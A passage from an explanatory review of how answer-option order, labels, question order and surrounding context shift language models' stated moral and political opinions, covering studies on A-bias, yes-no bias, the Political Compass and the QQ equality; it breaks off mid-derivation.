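# Order and Repetition Effects on the Stated Opinions of Language Models

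## What a model's stated opinion is and what can move it

Order and repetition effects are changes in a language model's answers caused by how the text around a question is arranged, or how often some of it is repeated, while the question's meaning stays the same. A language model is a program that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Researchers ask these systems moral and political questions, often from questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, and publish the answers as the model's opinions. Those answers can depend on which option is listed first, what the conversation covered earlier, an irrelevant number in the prompt, or how much one-sided text came before the question. Most of the terms for these effects come from survey research and cognitive psychology, because people show similar effects.

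### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text available to it when it answers: the operator's standing instructions, any documents, the earlier turns of the conversation and the question. From this text the model computes a score for every possible next token, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. This procedure follows from how models are trained. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains that such models learn to predict the next word from the text before it.

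A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A's score is higher by 1. At temperature 1 the model answers A in 73% of calls, at 0.5 in 88%, and at 0.2 in more than 99%. The University of Virginia lists 0.1 to 0.3 for focused answers and 0.8 to 1.0 for varied ones. At temperature 0 the program always takes the highest-scoring token.

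Opinions are hard to measure at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. At temperature 1, a model can give two different answers to the same question even if nothing has influenced it in between. At temperature 0, an influence that lowers the probability of answer A from 73% to 55% doesn't change the model's answer, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% looks like a complete reversal.

Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list several models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, that reject any temperature other than the default. Some models also write out reasoning before they answer, and according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users of that model cannot turn this off. The answer then depends partly on the written reasoning, so the probability of an answer is an average over all the lines of reasoning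 the model might have written.

Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a product adds it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's main interface as stateless, which means the developer sends the whole conversation with every request and can write the model's earlier turns. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes single text requests as stateless. Products with a memory store old turns or notes and put them back into the context, and both companies now offer to keep the conversation on their own servers. Stateless calls are convenient for experimenters because each call starts clean and the model sees only text that someone has supplied.

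### Stated opinion and shift

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a stated belief as a response *y* to a question *x*, drawn from a distribution $p(y \mid x)$. With the context made explicit, a stated opinion is p(answer | question, context). A model whose probability of "support" is 0.6 answers "support" in about 60 of 100 calls, which does not mean it is 60% convinced. The definition does not imply an inner belief. Geng and colleagues note that people's words and actions can diverge from what they think, and they measure only the outward responses of models.

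A shift is the change from an empty context to a filled one, $p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(y \mid x, c)$. If the probability of "support" falls from 0.80 to 0.65 after a document is added, the shift is minus 15 percentage points. An empty context still includes the instructions, the wording and the options, so the baseline already contains choices that could affect the answer. Order effects have no empty baseline because some option has to come first. The shift is instead the difference between the results under two orders, with no more reason to treat one result as the model's real answer than the other.

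How much an influence changes the model's answers also depends on how far ahead one answer starts. Suppose an influence lowers the score of "support" by 1. If "support" began one point ahead, its probability drops from 73% to 50%. If it began six points ahead, its probability drops only from 99.8% to 99.3%, which is too small a change to detect with an ordinary number of repeated calls. A model is saturated when it gives one answer with near certainty, as in the second case.

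Saturation is common. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) paired each of 20 items from OpinionQA, a set of American public-opinion questions, with five personas (descriptions of an imaginary respondent) and ran every pairing 50 times. All 50 answers were identical in 57 of the 100 pairings. The personas may have narrowed the answers, so this figure can't be applied directly to a model that answers without one.

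### The instruments and what each records

The simplest way to measure a model's stated opinion is a binary choice. Geng and colleagues wrote 51 political topics as pairs such as "Support stricter gun control laws" and "Oppose stricter gun control laws". A single answer shows which side the model picks but not how strongly it favors that side. Measuring strength requires asking the model many times or using the token probabilities.

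An agreement scale records how strongly a model favors one statement over another. In the same study, the scale runs from 0 (full agreement with the opposing statement) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (full agreement with the supporting statement). It can show a move from 80 to 65, which a binary choice would miss. But because the model answers with a number, other numbers in the context can shift its answer.

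The Political Compass Test is the best-known questionnaire in this field. It has 62 propositions with four answers each, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and no neutral option. An unpublished formula turns the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each between −10 and +10. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the public website. It found that 18 propositions count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither.

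With the formula in hand they could calculate what a purely mechanical respondent would score. One that always picks the first option lands at 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, a clearly authoritarian result from a respondent that ignores the propositions. A score near the centre is no safer to interpret, since random answers also average out there. The coordinates therefore record political content only after the researcher has ruled out habits of format. (A similar questionnaire, the 8 Values test, gives four scores in place of two and needs the same caution.)

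Survey items come from opinion polls and have no correct answer. Researchers usually use them to test whether the spread of a model's answers resembles the spread in a human population. They disagree somewhat about how to obtain the model's spread. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes the standard method, which reads the probabilities of the option tokens, and warns that these are usually much more concentrated than human opinion. The alternative is to ask the model to describe the distribution of human opinion in words. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that the described distribution is closer to the human one, while the token probabilities reflect what the model would answer. Token probabilities are the relevant measure for a study of stated opinions, because a description of how the public divides shows knowledge rather than a position.

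Moral dilemmas require a model to choose between conflicting principles. Geng and colleagues drew 39 principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice* and had language models write dilemmas around them. In one, a street artist collective wants to stage an amplified performance against surveillance but lacks the sound permit, and the model must say whether the city should allow the performance. Each option comes with a reason (protecting expression or enforcing the permit rules), so the choice reflects both the model's verdict and its preference for the reason given.

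Free text lets the model hedge or reject the question, but someone then has to convert the answer into data. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes a two-step version for simulated survey respondents, in which a classifier decides whether the text expresses a preference for exactly one of the options. Debevc and colleagues tried a similar procedure on the Political Compass and got systematically different coordinates from those of direct multiple choice, although they had only 12 strictly comparable pairs of prompts per model. The recorded opinion depends on how the second step interprets the text, so an error in that step can look like a change of opinion.

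### The human effects behind the vocabulary

Questionnaire designers have long worried about the order of answer options. People who choose from a list favour some positions, often the early ones when the list is printed and the late ones when an interviewer reads it aloud.

The questions that come before a given question can change how people answer it. In an American survey experiment of 1948, far more people were willing to admit Communist reporters to the United States if they had just answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The earlier question had made them think about fairness.

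Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to move toward a number or position presented earlier. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

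The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a statement as more likely to be true because they have encountered it before. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) had students rate plausible statements, some true and some false, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements repeated in every session and stayed flat for the new ones.

The mere exposure effect is broader. Robert Zajonc (1968) showed people nonsense words, invented characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each, without offering any argument in their favour. The more often people had seen an item, the more favourably they rated it.

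In these last two experiments, Hasher and colleagues measured judgements of fact, and Zajonc measured how favourably people rated things that carried no argument. Neither measured moral or political positions. Much of the work on repetition in language models likewise concerns ratings of truth or importance, so the claim that repetition changes political opinions needs separate evidence.

### One question, five ways in

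Suppose we ask a model whether it supports or opposes stricter gun control laws. Either "support" or "oppose" may come first, as option A. The text before the question may include an earlier item, perhaps about school shootings or the right to self-defence, and the model's reply to it. It may also include an anchor, such as a remark that another respondent chose 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. It may contain the sentence "Stricter gun laws reduce deaths" once or ten times, or a long text from one political side. Geng and colleagues gave models publications of up to 80,000 words, including *The Conservative Mind*, and then asked their survey questions again.

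A sensible respondent would treat these influences differently. Swapping two letters gives no reason to change one's view of gun laws, and seeing another respondent's number gives very little. An earlier question may reasonably affect the answer by clarifying what a later one means. A repeated sentence deserves some weight the first time, but hardly more the tenth unless the repetitions come from independent sources. Because the sentence is a claim of fact, a model might rate it as more likely to be true and still give the same answer about the law. A book may contain good arguments, and changing one's view in response to them is not a fault. But when a model's answer shifts after long reading, it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the amount of text.

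### Why it matters in practice

Debevc and colleagues criticize earlier studies for typically deriving political coordinates from a few runs of a questionnaire with a single prompt template. They sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other features for each test condition, and found that several of these features changed the scores considerably. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, report a similar pattern in smaller open models, where the wording of the prompt often mattered a great deal but temperature and related settings mattered little. Most of the models that Debevc and colleagues tested still came out on the libertarian left when the scores were averaged over all the variations. But a single run cannot show whether a score reflects such a tendency or the particular prompt used.

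Audits also tend to test a model with almost nothing in its context, while people increasingly use models with much more in theirs. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 accept a million tokens, enough for several books, and the company's hosted agents have had a memory feature since April 2026. Geng and colleagues imagine a user whose assistant slowly changes its stance on moral issues as the history grows. An audit with an empty context would miss this change. Geng and colleagues also point to evidence that people tend to trust these systems more as they use them.

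### Exposure in the context and exposure in training

A text can also influence a model through training, which changes the model's parameters, so the effect persists in every later call. Text in the context leaves the parameters unchanged and has no influence once it is gone. Anthropic's *Glossary* likewise distinguishes the context window, which it compares to a working memory, from the data used to train the model.

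Kamal and colleagues gave four open models further training on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral, and then ran the Political Compass Test about 2,700 times. Scores often moved, but the political datasets did not move them in a consistently different way from the neutral ones. For the Mistral model, both the economic and social scores changed significantly in all four types of task, whichever kind of text it had trained on. This training changed the models' parameters, and political text in a prompt may work quite differently. In the experiments that follow, researchers leave the parameters fixed and vary only the context.

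## The order and labels of the answer options

A model answering a multiple-choice question may respond to each option's position and label as well as to the question's content. The labels are usually letters or numbers, but in a yes/no question they are words with their own meanings. Researchers test for an option-order effect by repeating the question with the options rearranged or relabelled and checking whether the model still favors the same answer.

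### Census questions and the letter A

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports an early large test. The researchers put 25 multiple-choice questions to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions came from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, and covered topics such as sex, health insurance, employment and income, not politics or morals. For each question, the researchers listed the options under the letters A, B and so on, and took the model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to those letters.

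The researchers then repeated the questions with the options in different orders while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. If a model responds only to the content of the options, each letter should come up equally often over all the orders. They measured the departure from this as "A-bias", defined as $P(\text{"A"}) - 1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. With two options, a model that responds only to content scores 0, and one that always answers A scores 0.5. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to answer every question with the same letter. It was about as strong in models with instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests) as in base models, which lack it.

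In this set-up the option labelled A always comes first, so the bias could come from the letter or from the position. The researchers therefore also moved the option labelled A to other positions, and a substantial bias remained. The human preference for early options in a printed list, by contrast, depends only on position.

A bias of this size can reverse a conclusion. GPT-2 appears to represent a population with far too many men when the answers to the sex question are in their standard order, and one with far too many women when the order is reversed.

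Averaging a model's answers over all the orders cancels such biases. The researchers measured how evenly the averaged answers spread over the options using normalized entropy, which is 1 for an even split, 0 when one option gets everything, and about 0.47 for a 90–10 split between two options. The base models scored close to 1 on every question. The US population's answers are far less even on some questions, such as whether the respondent has given birth in the past year.

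Averaging a model's answers over both option orders removes the option-order effect from the estimate, but a 50–50 average alone does not show that the model has a balanced view. A model that always answers A will choose "male" when "male" is option A and "female" when "female" is option A, so its average is 50–50 even though every answer was certain. A model that gives each answer half the time under both orders has the same average.

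The averaged answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but they were closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, but they were closer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Census questions ask for facts about a respondent, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on opinions, using about 1,500 questions from American polls and about 2,300 from international surveys. An earlier study by Santurkar and colleagues had concluded that base models best match the views of lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. In the polls that study used, these groups' answers were the closest to an even split, so a program that answered at random would have seemed to share their opinions.

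### Values surveys and moral dilemmas

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja et al., 2023) compared models with people on several biases known from survey research. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, it too found that models' biases on multiple-choice surveys were generally not human-like. Research on people is therefore useful for choosing which features of a question to vary, but it poorly predicts which way a model's answers will move.

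A later study, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025), tested nine models on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious values. All nine were biased toward the last option, to varying degrees. This is hard to reconcile with a general bias toward the label A, which normally comes first. The direction of the effect apparently depends on the model and the prompt.

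A related problem appears in moral dilemmas, even without a list of options. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, in a separate call, whether they opposed it. A respondent who says "yes" to the first question should say "no" to the second. Models too often gave the same answer to both, which is now called yes-no bias. According to Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the inconsistency far exceeded people's sensitivity to such rewording and persisted when the researchers generated the answers again.

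A model's tendency to answer "no" whatever the question can mislead anyone who tests it with a single question. The model will seem to disapprove of something when asked "Do you approve of this?" and to approve of it when asked "Do you oppose this?"

### What a yes/no answer mixes together

Huang set out to find where the bias comes from. Each prompt contains a story, a question such as "Do you APPROVE" followed by a course of action, and an instruction to answer only with yes or no. A model that answers "yes" has affirmed the proposition, used the word "yes" and picked the option that comes first in the instruction. Any of these could have produced the answer. Replacing "approve" with "oppose" doesn't show which one did, because "yes" is still the affirmative answer, the same word and the first option.

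The solution is to cross the features, which means varying each of them independently and asking the question in every combination. The building block is a pair of questions that pose the same decision but differ in one feature. Each dilemma offers two courses. One breaks a moral rule or harms someone for a greater good, and the other follows the rule. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the rule-breaking course when endorsing it means saying "yes" (to "Do you approve?"). Let $p_-$ be the probability that it endorses the same course when that means saying "no" (to "Do you oppose?"). Then

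$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

The value $z$ estimates the model's stance with the influence of the answer word cancelled out. It ranges from −1 (always for the rule) to +1 (always for breaking it). The value $b$ measures the influence of the answer word with the stance cancelled out.

Suppose a model says "yes" to "approve" in 90% of calls and "no" to "oppose" in 50%. Then $z = 0.9 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.4$ and $b = 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. On average, the model endorses the course in 70% of calls, which is 0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1. But it endorses the course 40 percentage points more often when that means saying "yes". A consistent model with the same overall stance would endorse the course in 70% of calls with either wording, which gives $z = 0.4$ and $b = 0$.

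The same calculation works for position if $p_+$ is the probability when the course comes first and $p_-$ is the probability when it comes last. It also distinguishes the two models with a 50–50 average in the census example. Both have $z = 0$, but $b$ is 1 for the model that always answers A and 0 for the model that gives each answer half the time.

The comparison should use how often the model endorses the course, not how often it says "yes". A model that consistently approves of the course might say "yes" to "approve" in 95% of calls and to "oppose" in 5%. The 90-point difference comes entirely from its stance, and its $b$ is zero.

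To separate the word from its position, Huang also reversed the printed order, so that half the prompts offered "yes or no" and half "no or yes". Call the value of $b$ for the approve/oppose pair the flip contrast. When "yes" comes first, a pull toward the word "yes" and a pull toward the first position work together. When "no" comes first, they work against each other:

$$d_{\text{yes first}} = b_{\text{word}} + b_{\text{position}}, \qquad d_{\text{no first}} = b_{\text{word}} - b_{\text{position}}.$$

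Half the sum of the two contrasts is therefore the word term, and half their difference is the position term.

The word term still combines a tendency to say "yes" with a tendency to give the affirmative verdict, because "yes" always expresses that verdict in a yes/no question. Huang separated the two by replacing the words with letters. In one version the model answers "A" for yes or "B" for no, and in another the letters swap roles. Huang crossed this assignment with the approve/oppose wording and the printed order, which makes eight versions of each question. Across these versions, each letter and each position stands for "yes" half the time. If the model still gives the affirmative verdict more often than the negative one, neither the letter nor the position can explain the difference, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

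### What the crossing found

The experiment covered 20 established dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying, redistribution and sacrificing some people to save others. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The full study took 1.35 million stateless calls at temperature 1. Because some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, the main comparisons use the other 18. The number of calls makes the estimates for these dilemmas precise, but gives little evidence of how the models would answer others.

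The table gives results for five of the models with reasoning turned off. Positive values mean a pull toward "yes", toward the first position or toward the affirmative verdict, and the maximum is 1. The flip contrast is the one with "yes" printed first, so it equals the word term plus the position term. Verdict attachment comes from the separate questions with letters.

| Model | Flip contrast | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
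|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had the largest flip contrast in the study, at −0.91. It said "no" almost every time, whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. Most of this came from a tendency to choose the word "no" (−0.70), and the rest from a tendency to choose the option printed last (−0.21). When "no" is printed first, the two effects partly cancel and the contrast shrinks to about −0.48. The model's answers to these questions therefore show very little about its views on the dilemmas.

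For the Sonnet 4.5 split, Huang could use only 42.6% of the planned sets of matching questions, because each of the others had at least one reply that did not fit the required format. But the 95% interval for the word term runs from −0.78 to −0.60, so the missing data would have to be very unusual to remove the effect.

Answering "no" to both questions may not be inconsistent, since a person who is undecided about assisted dying could truthfully say that they neither approve of it nor oppose it. Huang accepts that forced yes/no answers can't fully rule out this reading, but gives several reasons to doubt it. When the models could answer in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5% of replies. The tendency to answer "no" also disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", although a neutral respondent would still have rejected both propositions. GPT-5.4-mini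 was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet its word term was only +0.01.

A further experiment supports Huang's interpretation. Huang asked one question about each of the two opposite courses of action, in the style of the original study by Cheung and colleagues, instead of changing only the verb. Sonnet 4.5 still rejected nearly everything, with a contrast of −0.96. Rejecting both courses is harder to excuse as neutrality when the story offers no third option.

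Replacing the words with letters did not remove bias from the answers. In the 11 dilemmas with usable data, Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.40 toward the letter B, and Opus 5 had one of 0.32. The pull in Opus 5 disappeared when the labels were 1 and 2. Sonnet 4.6 had a pull of only 0.05 toward the label 2, but one of 0.39 toward "I do not" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", even though each phrase stood for each verdict equally often. The pull grew in several models as the labels came closer to ordinary words for yes and no. An auditor who switches from words to letters may therefore replace one bias with another.

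### The model that nearly passed

When the answers were letters, GPT-5.6-Luna chose the affirmative verdict in about 71% of cases, while a consistent model would choose it in 50%. Its verdict attachment was +0.42. A conventional audit would have found the model almost unbiased, because its flip contrast was −0.08, with an interval that includes zero, and its word term was −0.03. It also said "yes" to about half of the yes/no questions, as a consistent model would when half of them ask about approval and half about opposition.

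Huang's figures imply that, with letters as answer labels, Luna agreed that it approved of the rule-breaking course of action in about 57% of calls and agreed that it opposed the same course in about 85%. On balance it leaned against the course, but it also agreed too readily with whichever proposition the question contained. Huang repeated the test with four other pairs of labels, including numerals, plus and minus signs, and Chinese words for yes and no. The tendency to agree appeared with every pair and at every level of reasoning, at between +0.16 and +0.42.

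The yes/no questions may have missed Luna's bias toward affirming because they measure the bias toward a word and the bias toward a verdict as a single sum, so an equally strong bias against the word "yes" could hide it. But Huang's other results give little sign of a bias against "yes" in Luna. With the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, its bias toward the word for yes was close to zero (+0.02), and with "I do" and "I do not" it leaned toward "I do" (+0.29). The bias toward affirming may also arise partly because the coded format requires the model to translate a verdict into a code.

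The wording of the question also matters. When Huang asked about the two opposite courses instead of swapping "approve" and "oppose", Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Its yes/no answers also showed a pull toward "no" of 0.29, where the original wording had shown almost none. Huang therefore limits the headline figure to the approve/oppose version. These results support the conclusion that a model can pass one balanced test and still give inconsistent answers when the format changes, but they do not show that Luna has a general tendency to agree of size 0.42.

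Sonnet 5 showed the same dependence on format. Its verdict attachment was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with numerals, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs. GPT-5.4-mini varied less, staying between +0.22 and +0.31 for the same three pairs of labels.

### What reasoning repaired and what it left

Reasoning before answering might remove these effects, since it gives a model more to go on than the form of the question. Huang tested this by running the same models with different reasoning settings, but the models often wrote no reasoning even when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 wrote none in 96.5% of calls, Sonnet 5 in 99.1% and Luna in 60.5%. Even with a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. Comparing "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" can therefore mean comparing two nearly identical conditions.

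Where models reasoned at length, the largest biases shrank. Sonnet 4.5's flip contrast went from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. At its maximum setting, Opus 5 was among the least biased cases in the study, with every component small.

But reasoning did not reduce every component. In Sonnet 4.6, the maximum setting almost eliminated the pull toward the last position, from −0.13 to −0.02, while the pull toward the word "no" barely changed, from −0.15 to −0.16. A model could weigh both courses without regard to their order and still write "no" too often, although Huang's experiment does not show why the word effect persisted. This comparison is less secure than the others because Huang ran the maximum setting about two weeks after the rest, and the strict rule for reading answers discarded about a third of the replies. A more lenient rule gave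 the same result.

More reasoning could also strengthen these effects. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no flip contrast without reasoning (+0.01), a clear pull toward "yes" at the low setting (+0.19) and a smaller one at the high setting (+0.11). Its verdict attachment with letters also rose and then fell, from +0.22 without reasoning to +0.32 at the low setting and +0.12 at the high setting.

In Luna, the verdict attachment fell by almost half across the three reasoning settings, from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22, while the pull toward the last position grew slightly. The flip contrast barely changed, at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09, so someone who looked only at that measure would wrongly conclude that reasoning made no difference.

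### Why the sizes differ

Other recent studies report much smaller effects. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas about topics such as work and family. Each dilemma had ten possible answers, each written to reflect the values of a different group of cultures, and the model had to choose one and justify it. They rotated the answers so that each group's answer appeared in every position equally often. They measured the effect of position with Cramér's V, which is 0 if a model picks all positions equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one. For the ten groups, V was between 0.05 and 0.09, which they describe as negligible.

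In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found a large effect of answer order in Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. They asked it 193 questions from the World Values Survey while it played various personas, and reversed the answer scale in half of the samples. Converted to a common scale from 0 to 1, the average answer was about 0.47 with the original order and 0.26 with the reversed one. This shift of roughly 0.20 toward the later options is more than half a step on a four-option scale. Versions of the model trained further on posts from particular demographic groups showed differences between 0.13 and 0.30, so the researchers attribute the effect to the underlying model.

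Part of the gap between these results and Sonnet 4.5's −0.91 exists because the studies measured different effects. The −0.91 is mainly an effect of the word "no", which neither of the other studies measured. Position accounts for −0.21, about the same size and in the same direction as the effect in Phi-3-mini.

The values of Cramér's V in CCD-Bench are also low partly because each question has ten options. With two options, V equals the size of Huang's position term, but with ten, even a fairly strong preference for one position produces a small V. If a model picks the first position in 15.6% of cases instead of the expected 10%, and spreads the rest evenly, V is only about 0.06, although the model chooses that position more than one and a half times as often as expected. The models in CCD-Bench did tend to prefer the first position. For nine of the ten cultural groups, they chose the group's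 answer more often than expected when it came first, and for one group the rate reached 15.6%. Because the rotation evened out this effect, "negligible" reasonably describes its influence on the study's overall ranking of cultures, but not the risk of asking each question once in a fixed order.

Rahman and Salam also pooled the answers of all 17 models before calculating these values. If some models favor early options and others late ones, pooling cancels much of the effect. Huang's results suggest this can happen. In the yes/no questions, both Gemini models leaned toward the first option, while every Claude model with a sizable position effect leaned toward the last. With other labels, the same model sometimes leaned the other way.

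The size of the bias also depends on how close the decision is. In CCD-Bench, position mattered least for the answers reflecting Nordic values, which the models chose most often, and most for the Eastern European ones, which they chose least. Huang found a similar pattern within single models. A model gave the same verdict in both versions of a dilemma when it clearly favored one course, but very different answers when it was nearly undecided. Because of this saturation, the same model can look robust on one set of questions and unstable on another. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, showed hardly any effect in Huang's test, but it clearly favored one course on most of the dilemmas. Further analysis suggested that both word and position influenced it, in opposite directions.

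The size of the model probably matters too. Williams and colleagues suggest that size is one reason for the strong effect in Phi-3-mini, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the strongest A-bias in the smallest models. But among the recent commercial models in Huang's study, neither scale nor release date predicted which biases a model would have. Sonnet 5 lacked the strong bias toward "no" found in the older Sonnet 4.5, but with letters as answers it showed a verdict attachment that Sonnet 4.5 did not.

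## The order of the questions

A questionnaire has an order of questions as well as an order of options within each question. When a researcher asks all the questions in one conversation, the model answers each one with the earlier questions and its own replies still in the context. A question-order effect is a difference between the answers the model gives to a question when that question comes first and when it follows another.

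### How an earlier answer affects a later one

Suppose a model answers "yes" to question B in 70% of calls when nothing comes before it. A researcher then asks question A first and leaves the reply in the conversation. The model says "yes" to B in 80% of calls after a "yes" to A, and in 50% after a "no". If it says "yes" to A 90% of the time, its overall rate of "yes" to B is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%, so asking A first raises the rate by 7 points. If it says "yes" to A two-thirds of the time, the overall rate is 70%, the same as without A, so there is no question-order effect even though the two answers are linked.

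Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the link between answers in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The questions came in pairs about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?", and some asked for an evaluation, such as whether most politicians are honest. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as "yes" and once as "no". The two conversations therefore differed in a single token, and any difference in the second answer must come from that token. The measure is the change in the logarithm of the odds of "yes":

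$$\kappa = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes after yes})}{P(\text{no after yes})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{yes after no})}{P(\text{no after no})}.$$

In the example above, $\kappa = \ln(0.8/0.2) - \ln(0.5/0.5) \approx 1.39$. A positive value means that a "yes" makes another "yes" more likely, and a negative value means that it makes one less likely.

Changing the first answer changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a "yes" to the first question made a "yes" to the second more likely in fewer than half of the pairs. The opposite shift can be reasonable, since a respondent who has just called chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby.

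The meaning of the questions can't explain everything, though. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's answers moved together in 12% of the pairs when the instructions told it to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and in 81% when they told it to be a helpful assistant. The questions and the inserted answers were the same in both cases.

These results show the effect of the recorded answer, which is only part of a question-order effect. Both conversations being compared contain the first question, so the measure leaves out any influence of the question itself. Armstrong also asked the models each question on its own, but used those answers for other purposes, such as gauging how certain the models were. Some of the inserted answers may be ones the model would almost never give. Saturation was also common, with the instruction-tuned models at least 99% certain of the second answer in about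 two-thirds of the pairs when asked the second question alone.

### Clinton and Gore

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) introduces a test for models with the standard human example, a Gallup poll from September 1997. Gallup asked half of the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then asked the same about Al Gore. It asked the other half about Gore first.

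| | Rated honest when asked first | Rated honest when asked second | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% | +7 points |
| Gore | 68% | 60% | −8 points |

Gore leads by 18 points in the ratings from the first position and by 3 points in those from the second. Each man's rating moved toward the other's. People may have thought of the two as a team, or felt it would be odd to trust one and not the other.

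Ratings can also move apart. If Clinton had fallen to 43% after Gore, and Gore had risen to 75% after Clinton, the gap would have grown from 18 points to 32. This happens when the first question sets a standard for comparison, so a politician looks worse after someone more trusted. The 1948 question about Communist reporters worked differently, by bringing a rule of fairness to mind.

Most questions in an ordinary survey don't affect each other the way the Clinton–Gore pair does. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) analyzed a survey that presented its questions to Facebook users in random order. The study found that people answered some questions differently early and late in the survey, but it detected no large, persistent effects of one question on another. Survey researchers remember the Clinton–Gore pair because its questions are so closely related.

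### The QQ equality

Hidden in the Clinton–Gore data is a regularity that the four percentages don't reveal. Call a respondent's answers a disagreement if one is "yes" and the other "no". The share of respondents who disagreed in this sense was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. With A and B as the two questions, the QQ equality states that

$$q = P(\text{answers disagree} \mid A \text{ first}) - P(\text{answers disagree} \mid B \text{ first}) = 0.$$

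For the poll, $q = 0.221 - 0.225 = -0.004$. Probability theory doesn't require $q$ to be close to zero, since different people answered in each order. But Kang, Wang and colleagues (2014) found that it was close to zero across 72 datasets, most of them national surveys.

"QQ" stands for "quantum question", because the prediction came from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. In the simplest version, an arrow represents the respondent's state of mind, and each possible answer is a direction. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction, and the probability of the next answer depends on the angle between the two answers' directions. That angle is the same whichever question comes first, so the two answers are equally likely to differ in either order. The model does not describe physical quantum processes in the brain.

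The equality can hold even when order effects are large. Kang measures these effects with an order-sensitivity score, the sum of the sizes of the two shifts, which for the poll is 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15. So the poll has a clear order effect even though $q$ is very close to zero.

Kang also compares $q$ with the order-sensitivity score. If the absolute value of $q$ is no larger than the score, then a direct influence of one question on the other could account for the whole pattern. A larger absolute value would require some further dependence on context. In the poll, the absolute value of $q$ is 0.004, far below the score of 0.15.

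### Why a habit of repetition passes

It would be tempting to give a model this test and conclude, if it passes, that it forms judgments as people do, or as the quantum model describes. Kang proves that a much simpler process also passes. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability $r$, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If the rates of "yes" in first position are $u$ and $v$, the probability of disagreement is

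$$(1 - r)\,[u(1-v) + (1-u)v].$$

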